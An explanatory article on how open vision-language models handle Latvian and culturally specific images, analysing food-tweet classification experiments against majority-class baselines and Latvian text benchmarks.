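# How open vision-language models perform in low-resource languages and on culturally specific images

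## Vision-language models, low-resource languages and how the gap is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning system that processes images and text together. It can find the photograph that fits a caption, choose between captions for a photograph, or answer a question about a photograph. Researchers develop and test most of these models in English. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (Manea and Libovický, 2025) reviews 33 models and 23 benchmarks that go beyond English and describes performance in less-resourced languages as lagging well behind.

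That lag can have two causes. A model may process the language of a question poorly, or it may process the question well enough but fail to recognise what is in the picture, because the dish or festival shown is familiar only in one place. A culturally specific image is one that people can fully understand only with such local knowledge.

Much of the research on both problems uses open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run. But Manea and Libovický note that companies releasing such models give few details about their training data or the languages in it, so outsiders trying to explain a weakness in Latvian usually have to guess how much Latvian a model was trained on.

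### How the two kinds of model work

A dual encoder, such as CLIP or SigLIP 2, has two networks, one for images and one for text. The image network cuts the picture into small squares called patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a vector. It processes these vectors as a sequence, much as a language model processes the words of a sentence, so each patch's vector comes to reflect the patches around it. It then pools the sequence into a single vector for the whole picture.

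On the text side a tokeniser splits the caption into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the text network turns these into a vector of the same length as the picture's. In the SigLIP models of *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) the length is 768, 1,024 or 1,152 numbers, depending on the size of the model. The usual score for a picture vector u and a text vector v is their cosine similarity:

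similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products; the bottom divides out the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training uses many pictures with their captions (400 million pairs, for CLIP) and adjusts both networks so that true pairs score high and mismatched pairs score low. Because a dual encoder doesn't generate text, a researcher who uses it as a classifier writes a short text for each possible answer, such as "a photo of soup" and "a photo of porridge", and picks the one that scores highest against the picture.

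A dual encoder processes images and text in separate networks, so an image's vector is the same whatever language the caption is in. If a model retrieves the right photograph for an English caption but the wrong one for its Latvian translation, the cause must be the translation, the tokens, or the vector the text network produces from them. Caption length can also matter. The model in *SigLIP 2* (2025) accepts at most 64 text tokens, and a language that needs more tokens for the same sentence reaches that limit sooner.

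A generative VLM, such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL or Gemma 3, also begins with an image encoder, often one taken from a dual encoder. According to *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026), Gemma and Qwen use the one from SigLIP 2. In a typical design, the encoder outputs features for each patch of the image rather than a single vector, and a connecting layer converts them into the kind of vectors that a language model uses for its own tokens. The language model, or backbone, then receives the converted image features and the question's tokens as one sequence. It generates an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the sequence.

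In a vision-language test, the question, the instruction around it, the answer options and the answer can be in different languages. Manea and colleagues, for example, wrote their instruction in English whatever the language of the captions, and acknowledged that this might favour English. A model's language backbone is also trained on text before it is trained with images, so the model can be fluent in a language without having been trained on images described in it. Manea and Libovický therefore count separately the languages a model supports implicitly, through text training, and explicitly, through training with images. Llama 3.2 supports eight languages implicitly and one explicitly.

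The architectures also suit different tests. A dual encoder compares image and text only when it computes the final score, which makes it fast at searching large collections but weaker at questions that need reasoning. A generative model can relate a word in the question to part of the image, but someone then has to decide whether its answer counts as correct.

Most tests of either kind are zero-shot, meaning that the model gets no worked examples in the prompt and no training on data from that task. (Work on multilingual models has a second use of the word: in "zero-shot cross-lingual transfer", researchers train a model on a task in English and test it on the same task in other languages.)

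### Low-resource languages, and Latvian among them

A low-resource language has little text available for training, and even less text paired with images. There is no agreed threshold, but researchers often use the tiers that Joshi and colleagues published in 2020, with English, German, Japanese and Arabic at the top. Manea and colleagues point out that these tiers are now six years old and partly reflect resources such as treebanks (collections of grammatically annotated sentences), which are not directly relevant to training a VLM. Counts of web text are a more direct guide.

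Latvian has about 1.5 million native speakers. It belongs to the Baltic branch of the Indo-European family, and its closest major living relative is Lithuanian. Its Latin alphabet has 33 letters, 11 of which carry a diacritic, such as ā, š and ķ. Latvian is also richly inflected. Nouns have seven cases and two numbers, and adjectives change with case, gender and definiteness. The English word "house" can be *māja*, *mājas*, *mājai*, *māju* or *mājā* in Latvian, depending on its role in the sentence. Each form is rarer than the English word would be in the same amount of text, and a tokeniser may split it into several pieces. The average number of tokens per word is called the tokeniser's fertility for that language. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024), a study of language models on Latvian school exams, classes Latvian as a low-resource language and says researchers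 know little about how well models handle such languages, because training data are limited and comprehensive benchmarks are missing.

Estimates of how limited the data are depend slightly on who does the counting. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) presents a web corpus of about 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages, excluding English. Standard Latvian accounts for 8.0 million of these documents (0.16%), compared with 496 million for German. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 24 billion documents for FineWeb, the English companion to FineWeb2. In the two corpora combined, fewer than three documents in ten thousand are Latvian. This somewhat overstates the contrast with English, because duplicate pages were removed only within each web crawl for FineWeb but across all crawls for FineWeb2.

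A fairer comparison needs one corpus that covers all three languages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) provides a text corpus that does, called HPLT v2, and *mOSCAR* (2024) provides one of web pages that contain both text and images.

| | English | German | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in HPLT v2 | 2,862 billion | 251.5 billion | 3.46 billion |
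| Words in FineWeb2 | left out | 262.3 billion | 5.37 billion |
| Images in mOSCAR | 205.4 million | 86.4 million | 3.9 million |

In HPLT v2, English has about 830 times as many words as Latvian, and German has 73 times as many. Word counts slightly understate the amount of Latvian text, because Latvian has no articles and often uses an ending where English uses a separate word. In characters, the English text is about 680 times as large. The ratios for images are smaller, at 52 to 1 for English and 22 to 1 for German, but the Latvian images in mOSCAR number only about a hundredth of the image-text pairs used to train CLIP.

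Still, Latvian ranks 39th by size on disk among the 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb2. In 70% of those combinations, more than half of the documents come from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects. A model that handles Latvian tolerably may be useless in most of the languages ranked below it.

### Scores, baselines and the language gap

The language gap is a model's score in English minus its score in another language on the same items, in percentage points. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly in English and 58% in Latvian has a gap of 12 points. How to interpret that gap depends on how well a model could score without seeing the images.

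Two baselines measure what a program would score without looking at the images. The chance level is the expected score from guessing evenly among the options, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. The majority-class baseline is the score from always giving the most common correct answer. If a test asks which of four meals a photograph shows, and "lunch" is right for 55% of the photographs, a program that always answers "lunch" scores 55%. The majority-class baseline can never be lower than the chance level.

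Penedo and colleagues rescale scores so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect result stays at 1:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Anything below the baseline counts as 0. They use chance as the baseline, but the formula works equally well with the majority-class figure. The table shows the results with the majority-class figure for three invented tests. A model gets the same raw scores on each test. All figures are percentages.

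| Invented test | Chance | Majority-class baseline | English, raw | Latvian, raw | English, rescaled | Latvian, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, all equally common | 25 | 25 | 70 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Two options, equally common | 50 | 50 | 70 | 58 | 40 | 16 |
| Four options, one of them right 55% of the time | 25 | 55 | 70 | 58 | 33 | 7 |

When the model switches from English to Latvian, it keeps nearly three quarters of its ability on the test with four balanced options, but only a fifth on the lopsided test. Even that fifth is doubtful, because with 1,000 questions the sampling error around 58% is about ±3 points, which makes the Latvian result hard to distinguish from that of a program that always answers "lunch". Comparing 58% only with the chance level of 25% would wrongly suggest that the model keeps much of its ability in Latvian on this test.

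Small gaps can also mislead. If the model had scored 57% in English on the lopsided test, its gap would have been close to zero, but it would have been equally useless in both languages. Checking how often a model gives each answer can help reveal this, because a model whose answers no longer depend on the question will often give mostly the same answer.

Language models can score differently when the same question is worded differently. Oepen and colleagues guard against this in their text benchmarks by writing three to seven prompts for each task and reporting the best result. Translating an English prompt into Latvian also changes its wording, so part of any gap measured with a single prompt may come from the change in wording.

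### The same pictures everywhere, or pictures from each place

A gap in scores between languages is only meaningful if the test items are the same, and multilingual benchmarks fall into two families depending on whether they are. In a parallel benchmark, every language has the same pictures and the same questions in translation. Only the language varies, so differences in score are due to language, provided the translations are good. A well-known earlier example without pictures is XNLI, which Conneau and colleagues built in 2018 by translating an English test of logical inference into 14 languages. About two thirds of the benchmarks in Manea and Libovický's survey rely on translation.

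The drawback is that the content usually comes from an English original. A Latvian version of such a test shows how well a model reads Latvian about kitchens and street signs in other countries. The text may also differ from what a Latvian would naturally write. Penedo and colleagues complain that many non-English tests are machine-translated and may even contain leftover English words. Some benchmark makers, including Manea and colleagues, do have native speakers correct the machine translation, though.

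Locally collected benchmarks, such as MaRVL (reasoning about pairs of images) and XM3600 (captioned photographs), use pictures taken in each region and text written by people who live there. They cover things that translated tests leave out. But the pictures, annotators and difficulty all change along with the language, and Manea and Libovický conclude that scores on such tests are never directly comparable across languages. If a model scores 80% on Indonesian items and 65% on Swahili items, it may be worse at Swahili, or the Swahili items may be harder.

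Collecting pictures locally and writing each question in both the local language and English partly solves this problem. Because both versions of a question use the same picture, the difference in the model's performance between them measures the language gap. If the model also fails in English, poor command of the local language cannot be the only cause.

The two families reflect two goals for a multilingual model, which Manea and Libovický call language neutrality and cultural awareness. A language-neutral model gives the same answer to the same input in every language, so it identifies a photograph of the Eiffel Tower as the Eiffel Tower in all of them. A culturally aware model can vary its answers with the setting. For example, an American asked to picture a family meal may think of turkey and pie at Thanksgiving, while a Japanese user may think of miso soup, and neither is wrong. Developers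 know how to train for neutrality, for instance by rewarding a model when it gives a caption and its translation similar vectors. Manea and Libovický found no training objective for cultural awareness, only the practice of adding authentic pictures and descriptions from more places. Cultural awareness also risks stereotyping, since a model that has learned to associate a country with its traditional dress may offer little else about it.

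A difference between a model's answers in two languages counts as an error only when the correct answer is the same in both, as when the model is asked to name a dish in a photograph. What people typically eat for breakfast varies by culture, so even a perfectly neutral model would get that question wrong for some people.

### Translating the input

The simplest remedy for a model that reads Latvian poorly is to translate the question into English with a translation system and give the model the English text with the original picture. The method is older than today's VLMs. Conneau and colleagues used it as a baseline when they released XNLI, under the name "translate test".

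Translating the input into English also helps show why a model scores poorly in Latvian. If the score rises to the English level, the model had the knowledge but failed to use it when asked in Latvian. If the score stays low, the cause is less clear. The model may not know what the picture shows, or the translation may have lost a key word, which is a real risk with the names of local dishes and customs that have no English equivalent.

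### What might cause the gap

Researchers have proposed several overlapping causes for the gap. The most obvious is a scarcity of training data. If it explains the gap, scores should be higher for languages with more text, and adding data in a language should narrow its gap. The link between scores and amount of text is hard to check because the data used to train a given model is undisclosed, and corpora such as FineWeb2 are only a proxy for it.

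Tokenisation could itself lower performance by breaking words into fragments that carry little meaning. Separating this effect from that of scarce data takes some care, because the languages that a tokeniser splits most heavily are often those with the least data.

Another possibility is that a model's internal representations are built around English. SigLIP 2's training data took 90% of its image-text pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in all other languages, a mixture chosen to balance quality on English and multilingual tests. A model trained on this mixture might capture the meaning of a Latvian caption and still place it further from the matching image than an English caption with the same meaning.

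Unlike all of these, missing cultural knowledge should lower scores in English too, and the drop should shrink when the prompt supplies the missing fact. Translation errors may have nothing to do with the VLM. They can be in the benchmark or be introduced when a researcher translates the input, and they lower the score even when the model works correctly.

Finally, a generative model can fail to give a usable answer. It may reply in the wrong language, describe the picture at length when the task calls for a single letter, or decline to choose. A scoring program marks all of these as wrong. If they are frequent enough, the score can fall below chance, which would not normally happen if the model simply didn't know the answers. A dual encoder cannot fail this way because it only ranks the options it is given.

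## Latvian food tweets: the same question with Latvian and English text

Matīss Rikters and Edison Marrese-Taylor, of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, tried to measure the language gap for Latvian. They gave open VLMs food photographs from Twitter (now X) with either the original Latvian tweet or an English translation. Some models scored much higher with the English text, and others scored about the same in both languages. But nearly all the scores were lower than a program could get by giving the same answer for every tweet, which limits what we can learn about Latvian from the comparison.

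### The tweets and the two questions

The tweets come from the Latvian Twitter Eater Corpus, which began in 2011 and collects tweets containing any of 363 Latvian keywords about food and eating, in their various inflected forms. By 2024 it held more than 2.5 million tweets from over 170,000 users. Between 5% and 20% of each month's tweets have a picture. For *Annotations for Exploring Food Tweets From Multiple Aspects*, Rikters, Marrese-Taylor and Vīksna (2024) hand-labelled 812 recent tweets with pictures.

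They borrowed their labels from Vempala and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2019), in *Categorizing and Inferring the Relationship between the Text and Image*, who had studied English tweets by users in the United States. One use they had in mind was an app that saves screen space by hiding pictures that add nothing to a tweet. Their scheme has two yes/no questions:

- Does the image add to the meaning of the text? The answer is yes if the picture supplies information that the text lacks, or shows something that the text only refers to.
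- Is the text represented in the image? The answer is yes if the picture shows at least some of the things that the text mentions. It is no if the text merely comments on the picture, expresses a feeling about it, or has nothing to do with it.

Two yes/no answers give four classes. "Tacos are the best" above a photograph of tacos is "no, yes", because the picture adds nothing to the text but shows what it mentions. "Awesome!" is "yes, no" if readers need the picture to know what is awesome.

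One of the Latvian tweets reads *Brokastis ēd! Nu ēd, ēd!!!*, which Rikters and colleagues translate as "Eat breakfast! Well, eat, eat!!!" The photograph shows an angry-looking cat on a chair. The text doesn't mention a cat, and the annotators judged that the picture does not represent the text, so the answer to the "represented" question is no. The answer to the "adds" question is yes, because the picture leads a person to read the words as the cat's thoughts. The tweet therefore belongs in the class "yes, no". To classify it correctly, a model has to understand a short, informal Latvian sentence, recognise the cat and its mood, and infer that the words are the cat's.

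This is hard for people too. Vempala and Preoţiuc-Pietro measured agreement among their annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.71 on the "adds" question but only 0.46 on the "represented" question, partly because annotators needed specific knowledge, such as what a singer named in the tweet looks like. The "represented" question was also difficult for a classifier they trained on 3,576 of the tweets, which were in English. Its weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases with false alarms, was 0.81 for "adds" and 0.58 for "represented". Always giving the most common answer scored 0.37 and 0.44.

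### LLaVA in 2024

Rikters and colleagues tested LLaVA, an early open generative VLM. They asked the two questions in separate prompts, each containing the tweet, the question in English and a request to reply "Yes" or "No". A tweet counted as correct only if the two answers together put it in the right class. They ran the test once with the Latvian tweets and once with English translations from Tilde MT, an online translation system. They noted that LLaVA's language model, Vicuna, is not inherently multilingual.

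| Class (adds, represented) | Tweets in class | Chosen, Latvian text | Correct, Latvian text | Chosen, English text | Correct, English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 392 | 240 | 113 | 336 | 172 |
| yes, no | 72 | 442 | 35 | 379 | 35 |
| no, yes | 296 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 6 |
| no, no | 52 | 99 | 12 | 77 | 13 |
| Total | 812 | 812 | 168 | 812 | 226 |

LLaVA classified 168 of the 812 tweets (20.69%) correctly with Latvian text and 226 (27.83%) with English translations. Translating the input appears to have improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

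However, 392 of the tweets belong to a single class, so a program that answered "yes, yes" every time would score 48.28%, far above LLaVA in either language. Answering each question by coin toss would score 25% on average, which is also higher than LLaVA's score on the Latvian text.

The table's counts also show that, with Latvian text, LLaVA's answers were no more accurate than the same answers shuffled at random among the tweets. LLaVA answered "yes, yes" 240 times, and 392 of the 812 tweets are in that class, so about 116 of those answers would be correct after shuffling. The same calculation gives 39, 11 and 6 for the other three classes. The total is about 173, slightly more than the 168 that LLaVA got right.

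Shuffling LLaVA's answers for the English text gives about 208 correct, compared with its actual score of 226. Random shuffles would typically vary by about 10 either way, so this is weak evidence that LLaVA made some use of the translated text. LLaVA got 58 more tweets right with the English text than with the Latvian, but 35 of those would be expected from its new mix of answers alone. It said that the picture represented the text for 33% of the Latvian tweets and 44% of the English ones. The picture actually represents the text in 85% of the tweets, so answering "yes" more often would raise LLaVA's score even if it chose the tweets at random.

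It is also unclear which model produced these results. A footnote in the 2024 paper names a version of LLaVA built on Vicuna 1.3 with 13 billion parameters, but the 2025 follow-up attributes the same two percentages to LLaVA 1.5 with 7 billion.

### Five newer models in 2025

Rikters and Marrese-Taylor (2025), in *Image-Text Relation Prediction for Multilingual Tweets*, tried to fix several weaknesses of the earlier test. To make the two big classes less dominant, they kept all 124 tweets from the small classes and drew 113 at random from each big one. This gave 350 tweets, split 113, 72, 113 and 52 in the order of the table above. A professional translator translated them into English so that machine translation errors would not affect the scores. The researchers also reported results for each question separately.

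They chose five open models from 2024 that could run on a single gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The number after each model's name in the table below is its size in billions of parameters. Each model went through the tweets ten times with different random seeds, because generative models usually pick each token partly at random, so their answers can vary between runs. The instructions were in English throughout. Llama 3.2's prompt differed slightly from the others' because it needed an extra instruction to write its answer in a fixed pattern and explain it.

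The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last four rows, calculated from the class sizes, show what a program would score if it gave the same pair of answers to every tweet. Its score would not depend on the language.

| Model | Class, Latvian | Class, English | "Adds", Latvian | "Adds", English | "Represented", Latvian | "Represented", English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 23.40 | 24.46 | 51.57 | 52.17 | 41.37 | 43.86 |
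| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 19.43 | 28.91 | 51.11 | 53.20 | 34.60 | 51.40 |
| Phi 3.5 4B | 18.14 | 25.14 | 48.49 | 48.31 | 38.71 | 49.14 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 15.71 | 15.71 | 47.71 | 47.43 | 35.43 | 37.14 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 33.07 | 33.83 | 52.29 | 52.11 | 69.21 | 66.77 |
| Always "yes, yes" | 32.29 | 32.29 | 52.86 | 52.86 | 64.57 | 64.57 |
| Always "yes, no" | 20.57 | 20.57 | 52.86 | 52.86 | 35.43 | 35.43 |
| Always "no, yes" | 32.29 | 32.29 | 47.14 | 47.14 | 64.57 | 64.57 |
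| Always "no, no" | 14.86 | 14.86 | 47.14 | 47.14 | 35.43 | 35.43 |

Rikters and Marrese-Taylor found that LLaVA-NeXT 13B and Phi 3.5 did far better with English text than with Latvian, gaining 9.5 and 7.0 points. They describe LLaVA-NeXT 7B, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 as "not very sensitive to the input language". Their baseline is the older LLaVA result, 25.71% on the 350 tweets with English text. LLaVA-NeXT 13B and Llama 3.2 both beat it, though only Llama's lead was statistically significant.

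The majority-class baseline is harder to beat. Two classes tie as the largest, with 32.29% of the tweets each, and only Llama 3.2 scores above that figure. It leads by about three tweets out of 350 with Latvian text and five with English, well within the sampling error of roughly 5 points. On a scale where the majority-class baseline is 0 and a perfect score is 100, Llama gets 1 in Latvian and 2 in English, and every other model gets 0 in both.

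### Insensitive to the language, or to the tweet?

The three models with small gaps may have understood both languages equally well, or ignored the text in both. Comparing the models with the constant answers helps to tell which explanation is right.

Qwen2-VL is the clearest case. With Latvian text, it scored 35.43% on the "represented" question (124 of 350 tweets), exactly what always answering "no" would score. On the "adds" question it got 167 right, two more than always answering "no" would. Its class score is three tweets higher than answering "no" to both questions every time would give. With English text, its answers move a few tweets further from the constant answer, but its class score stays the same. By far the simplest explanation is that Qwen2-VL said "no" to nearly everything, which would also account for the identical scores across all ten runs. However, other patterns of answers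 could have produced the same totals.

LLaVA-NeXT 7B looks stable across languages only because its scores are averaged over ten runs. In one Latvian run, its accuracy on the "represented" question was about 21 points away from its average of 41%. This would fit a model that answered "no" to almost every tweet in about eight runs and "yes" to almost every tweet in the other two. If so, the random seed affected its answers far more than the language or content of the tweet did. Its "adds" scores are close to those for always answering "yes".

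On the "represented" question, Llama 3.2 got about 242 tweets right with Latvian text, 16 more than if it had always answered "yes". With English text, the lead was about 8. It could perhaps pick out some of the tweets whose text had nothing to do with the picture, in both Latvian and English. That would be a modest success, since Llama 3.2 explicitly supports only English with images. But a 16-tweet lead on a sample this small is no more than suggestive, and on the "adds" question the model did slightly worse than if it had always answered "yes".

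The two models with large language gaps need the same check. With English text instead of Latvian, LLaVA-NeXT 13B's accuracy on the "represented" question rose from 35% to 51%, still below the 65% from always answering "yes". A program that always answered "yes" to the "adds" question, and answered "yes" to the "represented" question for a random 55% of tweets, would score about 51% on the "represented" question and 27% on the class. LLaVA-NeXT 13B scored 28.91% on the class, so nearly all of its 9.5-point gain could come from answering "yes" more often, without any improvement in identifying which tweets should get a "yes". A similar calculation for Phi 3.5 accounts for most of its 7-point gain.

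The change in language did affect the results, but probably by shifting the balance of "yes" and "no" answers more than by changing the models' ability to do the task. A model with poor Latvian may answer "no" more often because it can't match the sentence to the picture. That would lower its score on these tweets, where "yes" is usually right. Confirming this would require counts of each model's "yes" and "no" answers in each language, as in the table for the 2024 test.

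The tweets therefore provide some evidence that small open models from 2023 and 2024 responded differently to Latvian and English text. They don't provide a usable estimate of how much worse those models understood Latvian, because a model that cannot do a task in English can hardly do worse in Latvian. They also don't show that Llama 3.2 and Qwen2-VL understood Latvian as well as English.

The experiments also can't separate the effect of language from that of local knowledge. In one tweet, the writer wonders what drug the bakers put in "this treat" and could go on eating it until spring. Only the photograph shows what the treat is. A model that doesn't recognise a Latvian pastry would have trouble with such a tweet in either language, and none of the experiments tested whether naming the food helped. Rikters and colleagues warn that results on tweets about one subject, full of internet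 slang, cannot be generalised to Latvian as a whole.

### Machine translation and Latvian instructions

Replacing machine translation with human translation removed one possible source of error, but it is hard to tell how much this mattered because neither study compares a model's scores on machine and human translations of the same tweets. The researchers did measure how closely several translation systems match a human translator, using a separate set of 744 food tweets in 2024 and the tweets with pictures in 2025. BLEU counts words and short phrases shared with the human translation, and ChrF does the same with sequences of characters. Both run from 0 to 100.

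| System | BLEU, 2024 | ChrF, 2024 | BLEU, 2025 | ChrF, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilde MT | 48.28 | 68.21 | 52.63 | 67.94 |
| Google Translate | 43.09 | 65.75 | 63.49 | 75.56 |
| DeepL | not tested | not tested | 59.19 | 72.20 |
| Opus MT (open) | 41.73 | 62.38 | 54.50 | 68.77 |
| mBART (open) | 33.36 | 54.45 | not tested | not tested |

Tilde MT ranked first in 2024, which made it a sensible choice for translating LLaVA's input, but it ranked last in 2025 on the tweets relevant here. It also scored lowest on COMET, which uses a trained neural network to judge translations. Rikters and colleagues consider BLEU scores between 40 and 50 fairly usable, so the translations LLaVA received were probably decent but not the best available. Average scores can also hide specific losses, such as missing emoji, which may be the only sign that a tweet's writer is joking. The open translation models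 often dropped some or all of the emoji.

In all the results so far, only the tweet changed language. Rikters and Marrese-Taylor also tried writing the instructions in Latvian, but left out the results because every model often produced gibberish, repetitions, empty replies or other output that they couldn't score. *Classifying the Relation Between Images and Text on Social Media*, their companion paper from March 2025, gives figures for all five models except Llama 3.2. Many replies were not a plain yes or no, so they had to check by hand whether each one contained an answer.

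LLaVA-NeXT 13B failed to answer between 58 and 75 of the 350 tweets (up to 21%), Phi 3.5 between 5 and 17, and LLaVA-NeXT 7B between 1 and 3. The paper lists no such failures for Qwen2-VL. These failures are less severe than the other paper describes, presumably because people read the answers by hand and accepted many that a scoring program would have rejected.

LLaVA-NeXT 7B got its best result when the tweets and instructions were both in Latvian. It scored 32.43% on the class, 52.80% on "adds" and 64.54% on "represented", and its scores hardly changed between runs. Always answering "yes, yes" would give almost the same scores: 32.29%, 52.86% and 64.57%. The Latvian instructions seem to have led the model to answer "yes" to everything, which raised its class score by 9 points over the same tweets with English instructions. Someone looking only at the averages might conclude that the model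 follows instructions better in Latvian than in English.

Marrese-Taylor and Rikters also added worked examples to the prompt, using the English text. They gave the models between one and five sets, each containing one tweet from every class, but left out the pictures because the models became unstable when given several images. With five sets, LLaVA-NeXT 7B rose from 24.46% to 29.11%. LLaVA-NeXT 13B fell from 28.91% to 23.09%, Phi 3.5 fell by about 5 points, and Qwen2-VL never got above 18.29%. No model reached the majority-class baseline of 32.29%.

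### The ranking reverses on English tweets

For comparison, Rikters and Marrese-Taylor ran the five models on 450 of the English tweets that Vempala and Preoţiuc-Pietro had collected. The order of the models changed almost completely. LLaVA-NeXT 13B came first with 39.11% on the class, followed by Phi 3.5 with 36.44%, Qwen2-VL with 33.11% and LLaVA-NeXT 7B with 31.11%. Llama 3.2, which was far ahead on the Latvian tweets, came last with 22.22%. Rikters and Marrese-Taylor conclude that Llama 3.2 and Qwen2-VL handle a change of language well but are very sensitive to the kind of data.

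A simpler explanation is that the models may give nearly the same answer to every question. The most common class among the English tweets is "no, no", at 32%, and the least common is "yes, yes", at 19%. In the Latvian set, "no, no" is the smallest class and "yes, yes" is one of the two largest. A model that nearly always says "yes" would therefore do well on the Latvian tweets and badly on the English ones, and a model that nearly always says "no" would do the opposite. The table compares the two models' results, in per cent, with those from always answering "yes" or always answering "no". The figures for the Latvian tweets are for the version with English text.

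| | Latvian tweets: class | "Adds" | "Represented" | English tweets: class | "Adds" | "Represented" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 15.7 | 47.4 | 37.1 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| Always "no, no" | 14.9 | 47.1 | 35.4 | 32.4 | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 33.8 | 52.1 | 66.8 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| Always "yes, yes" | 32.3 | 52.9 | 64.6 | 19.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 |

In all twelve comparisons, the model's score is within 3.4 points of the score from giving the same answer every time. Qwen2-VL's class score was more than twice as high on the English tweets as on the Latvian ones, but the score from always answering "no" also more than doubles.

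The other two leading models showed some ability on the English tweets. In the companion paper's ten-run version of this test, LLaVA-NeXT 13B averaged 36.82% and Phi 3.5 averaged 35.47%, both above the 32.4% for always answering "no, no". Phi 3.5 also scored 62% on the "adds" question, 6 points better than always answering "no". With translated Latvian tweets, both models fell below the majority-class baseline.

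Poor command of Latvian cannot explain that drop, because the text was in English both times. The Latvian photographs may be less familiar to the models, or food tweets may be harder to classify. The annotators may also have applied the questions differently. They judged that the picture represented the text in 85% of the Latvian tweets, compared with 40% in Vempala and Preoţiuc-Pietro's full English collection. Much of that difference could be real, because people tend to photograph the food they are tweeting about. But English-speaking annotators agreed only moderately on this question, so a more generous reading of "represented" could account for some of the difference.

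### The same models on other benchmarks

All three models that seemed insensitive to language on the tweets show a language gap on tests they can do. For Qwen2-VL, the best evidence comes from *MVL-SIB* (Schmidt, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a parallel benchmark in 205 languages. Its sentences come from Flores, a collection of professional translations that includes Latvian. In one task, a model reads a sentence and chooses which of four photographs fits its topic, such as health or sports. Chance is 25%, and the instructions are always in English. *MVL-SIB* compares models of all sizes on this task in English and a dozen other languages, of which Lithuanian is the closest to Latvian.

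Qwen2-VL 7B scored 71.7% with English sentences and 63.6% with Lithuanian ones, a gap of 8 points. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the photographs with the names of the topics, it scored 89.1% in English and 81.7% in Lithuanian. The gap was almost as large without photographs, which suggests that most of it comes from reading the sentence. InternVL 2.5 8B, another open model of similar size, had a gap of 16 points with photographs and 14 without.

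Larger models scored almost the same in English and Lithuanian. In a version of the task with three sentences on the same topic instead of one, Qwen2-VL 72B scored 88.5% in English and 89.1% in Lithuanian, and InternVL 2.5 38B scored 92.1% and 91.0%. So the models that Rikters and Marrese-Taylor could fit on one graphics card are a poor guide to what larger open models could do, even at the time. But these scores are for Lithuanian rather than Latvian, and choosing between broad topics is much easier than interpreting a joke about a cat.

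The evidence on Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-NeXT comes from ALM-bench, a 100-language benchmark that Vayani, Dissanayake and colleagues introduced in *All Languages Matter* (2024). It has 22,763 questions, about three quarters of them on cultural subjects such as food, festivals and architecture. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) reports results on 39 of the languages. Llama 3.2 11B scored 78.5% in English and averaged 56.6% across the other languages, with 63.5% in Czech and 58.0% in Bulgarian. LLaVA-NeXT 7B scored 68.0% in English and averaged 42.4% in the others. But Vayani and colleagues collected separate cultural photographs for each language, so these gaps are not due to language alone.

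All of these models are now about two years old. A search of preprints in December 2026 found no test of newer open models on images with Latvian text, though one may exist elsewhere. Recent parallel benchmarks don't necessarily include Latvian. *PaMuk-Bench* (November 2026), which tests image captioning, retrieval and generation with the same prompts in every language, covers Arabic, Danish, English, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian.

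## Latvian without images: text benchmarks and tokenisation

Qwen2-VL 7B's gap between English and Lithuanian was nearly the same with photographs as without them, so much of a VLM's language gap may come from its language-model backbone. Tests of open language models on Latvian text support this, at least for small models. On reading comprehension, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters score more than 20 points lower in Latvian than in English, while the best large models score only 3 to 5 points lower.

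### Reading a passage in Latvian

The clearest evidence comes from Belebele, a parallel benchmark of 900 questions. A model reads a short passage from Flores and picks one of four answers. People fluent in English and Latvian translated the items without machine translation. In *First Steps in Benchmarking Latvian in Large Language Models*, Skadiņa, Bakanovs and Darģis (2025) ran open models on the English and Latvian versions, with instructions in the passage's language. They asked each question three times and gave credit only if all three answers were right. A model guessing at random would score under 2% this way, compared with 25% if each question were asked once.

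They also translated the Latvian version into English with DeepL. They wanted to study machine-translated benchmarks, but the last column of the table also serves as a test of translating the input. All figures are percentages.

| Model | English | Latvian | Gap | Latvian translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 83 | 58 | 25 | 69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94 | 88 | 6 | 82 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 94 | 91 | 3 | 85 |
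| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 | 63 | 24 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 87 | 7 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96 | 92 | 4 | 87 |
| Qwen2 7B | 89 | 67 | 22 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94 | 78 | 16 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96 | 91 | 5 | 85 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 96 | 85 | 11 | 87 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 95 | 94 | 1 | 87 |

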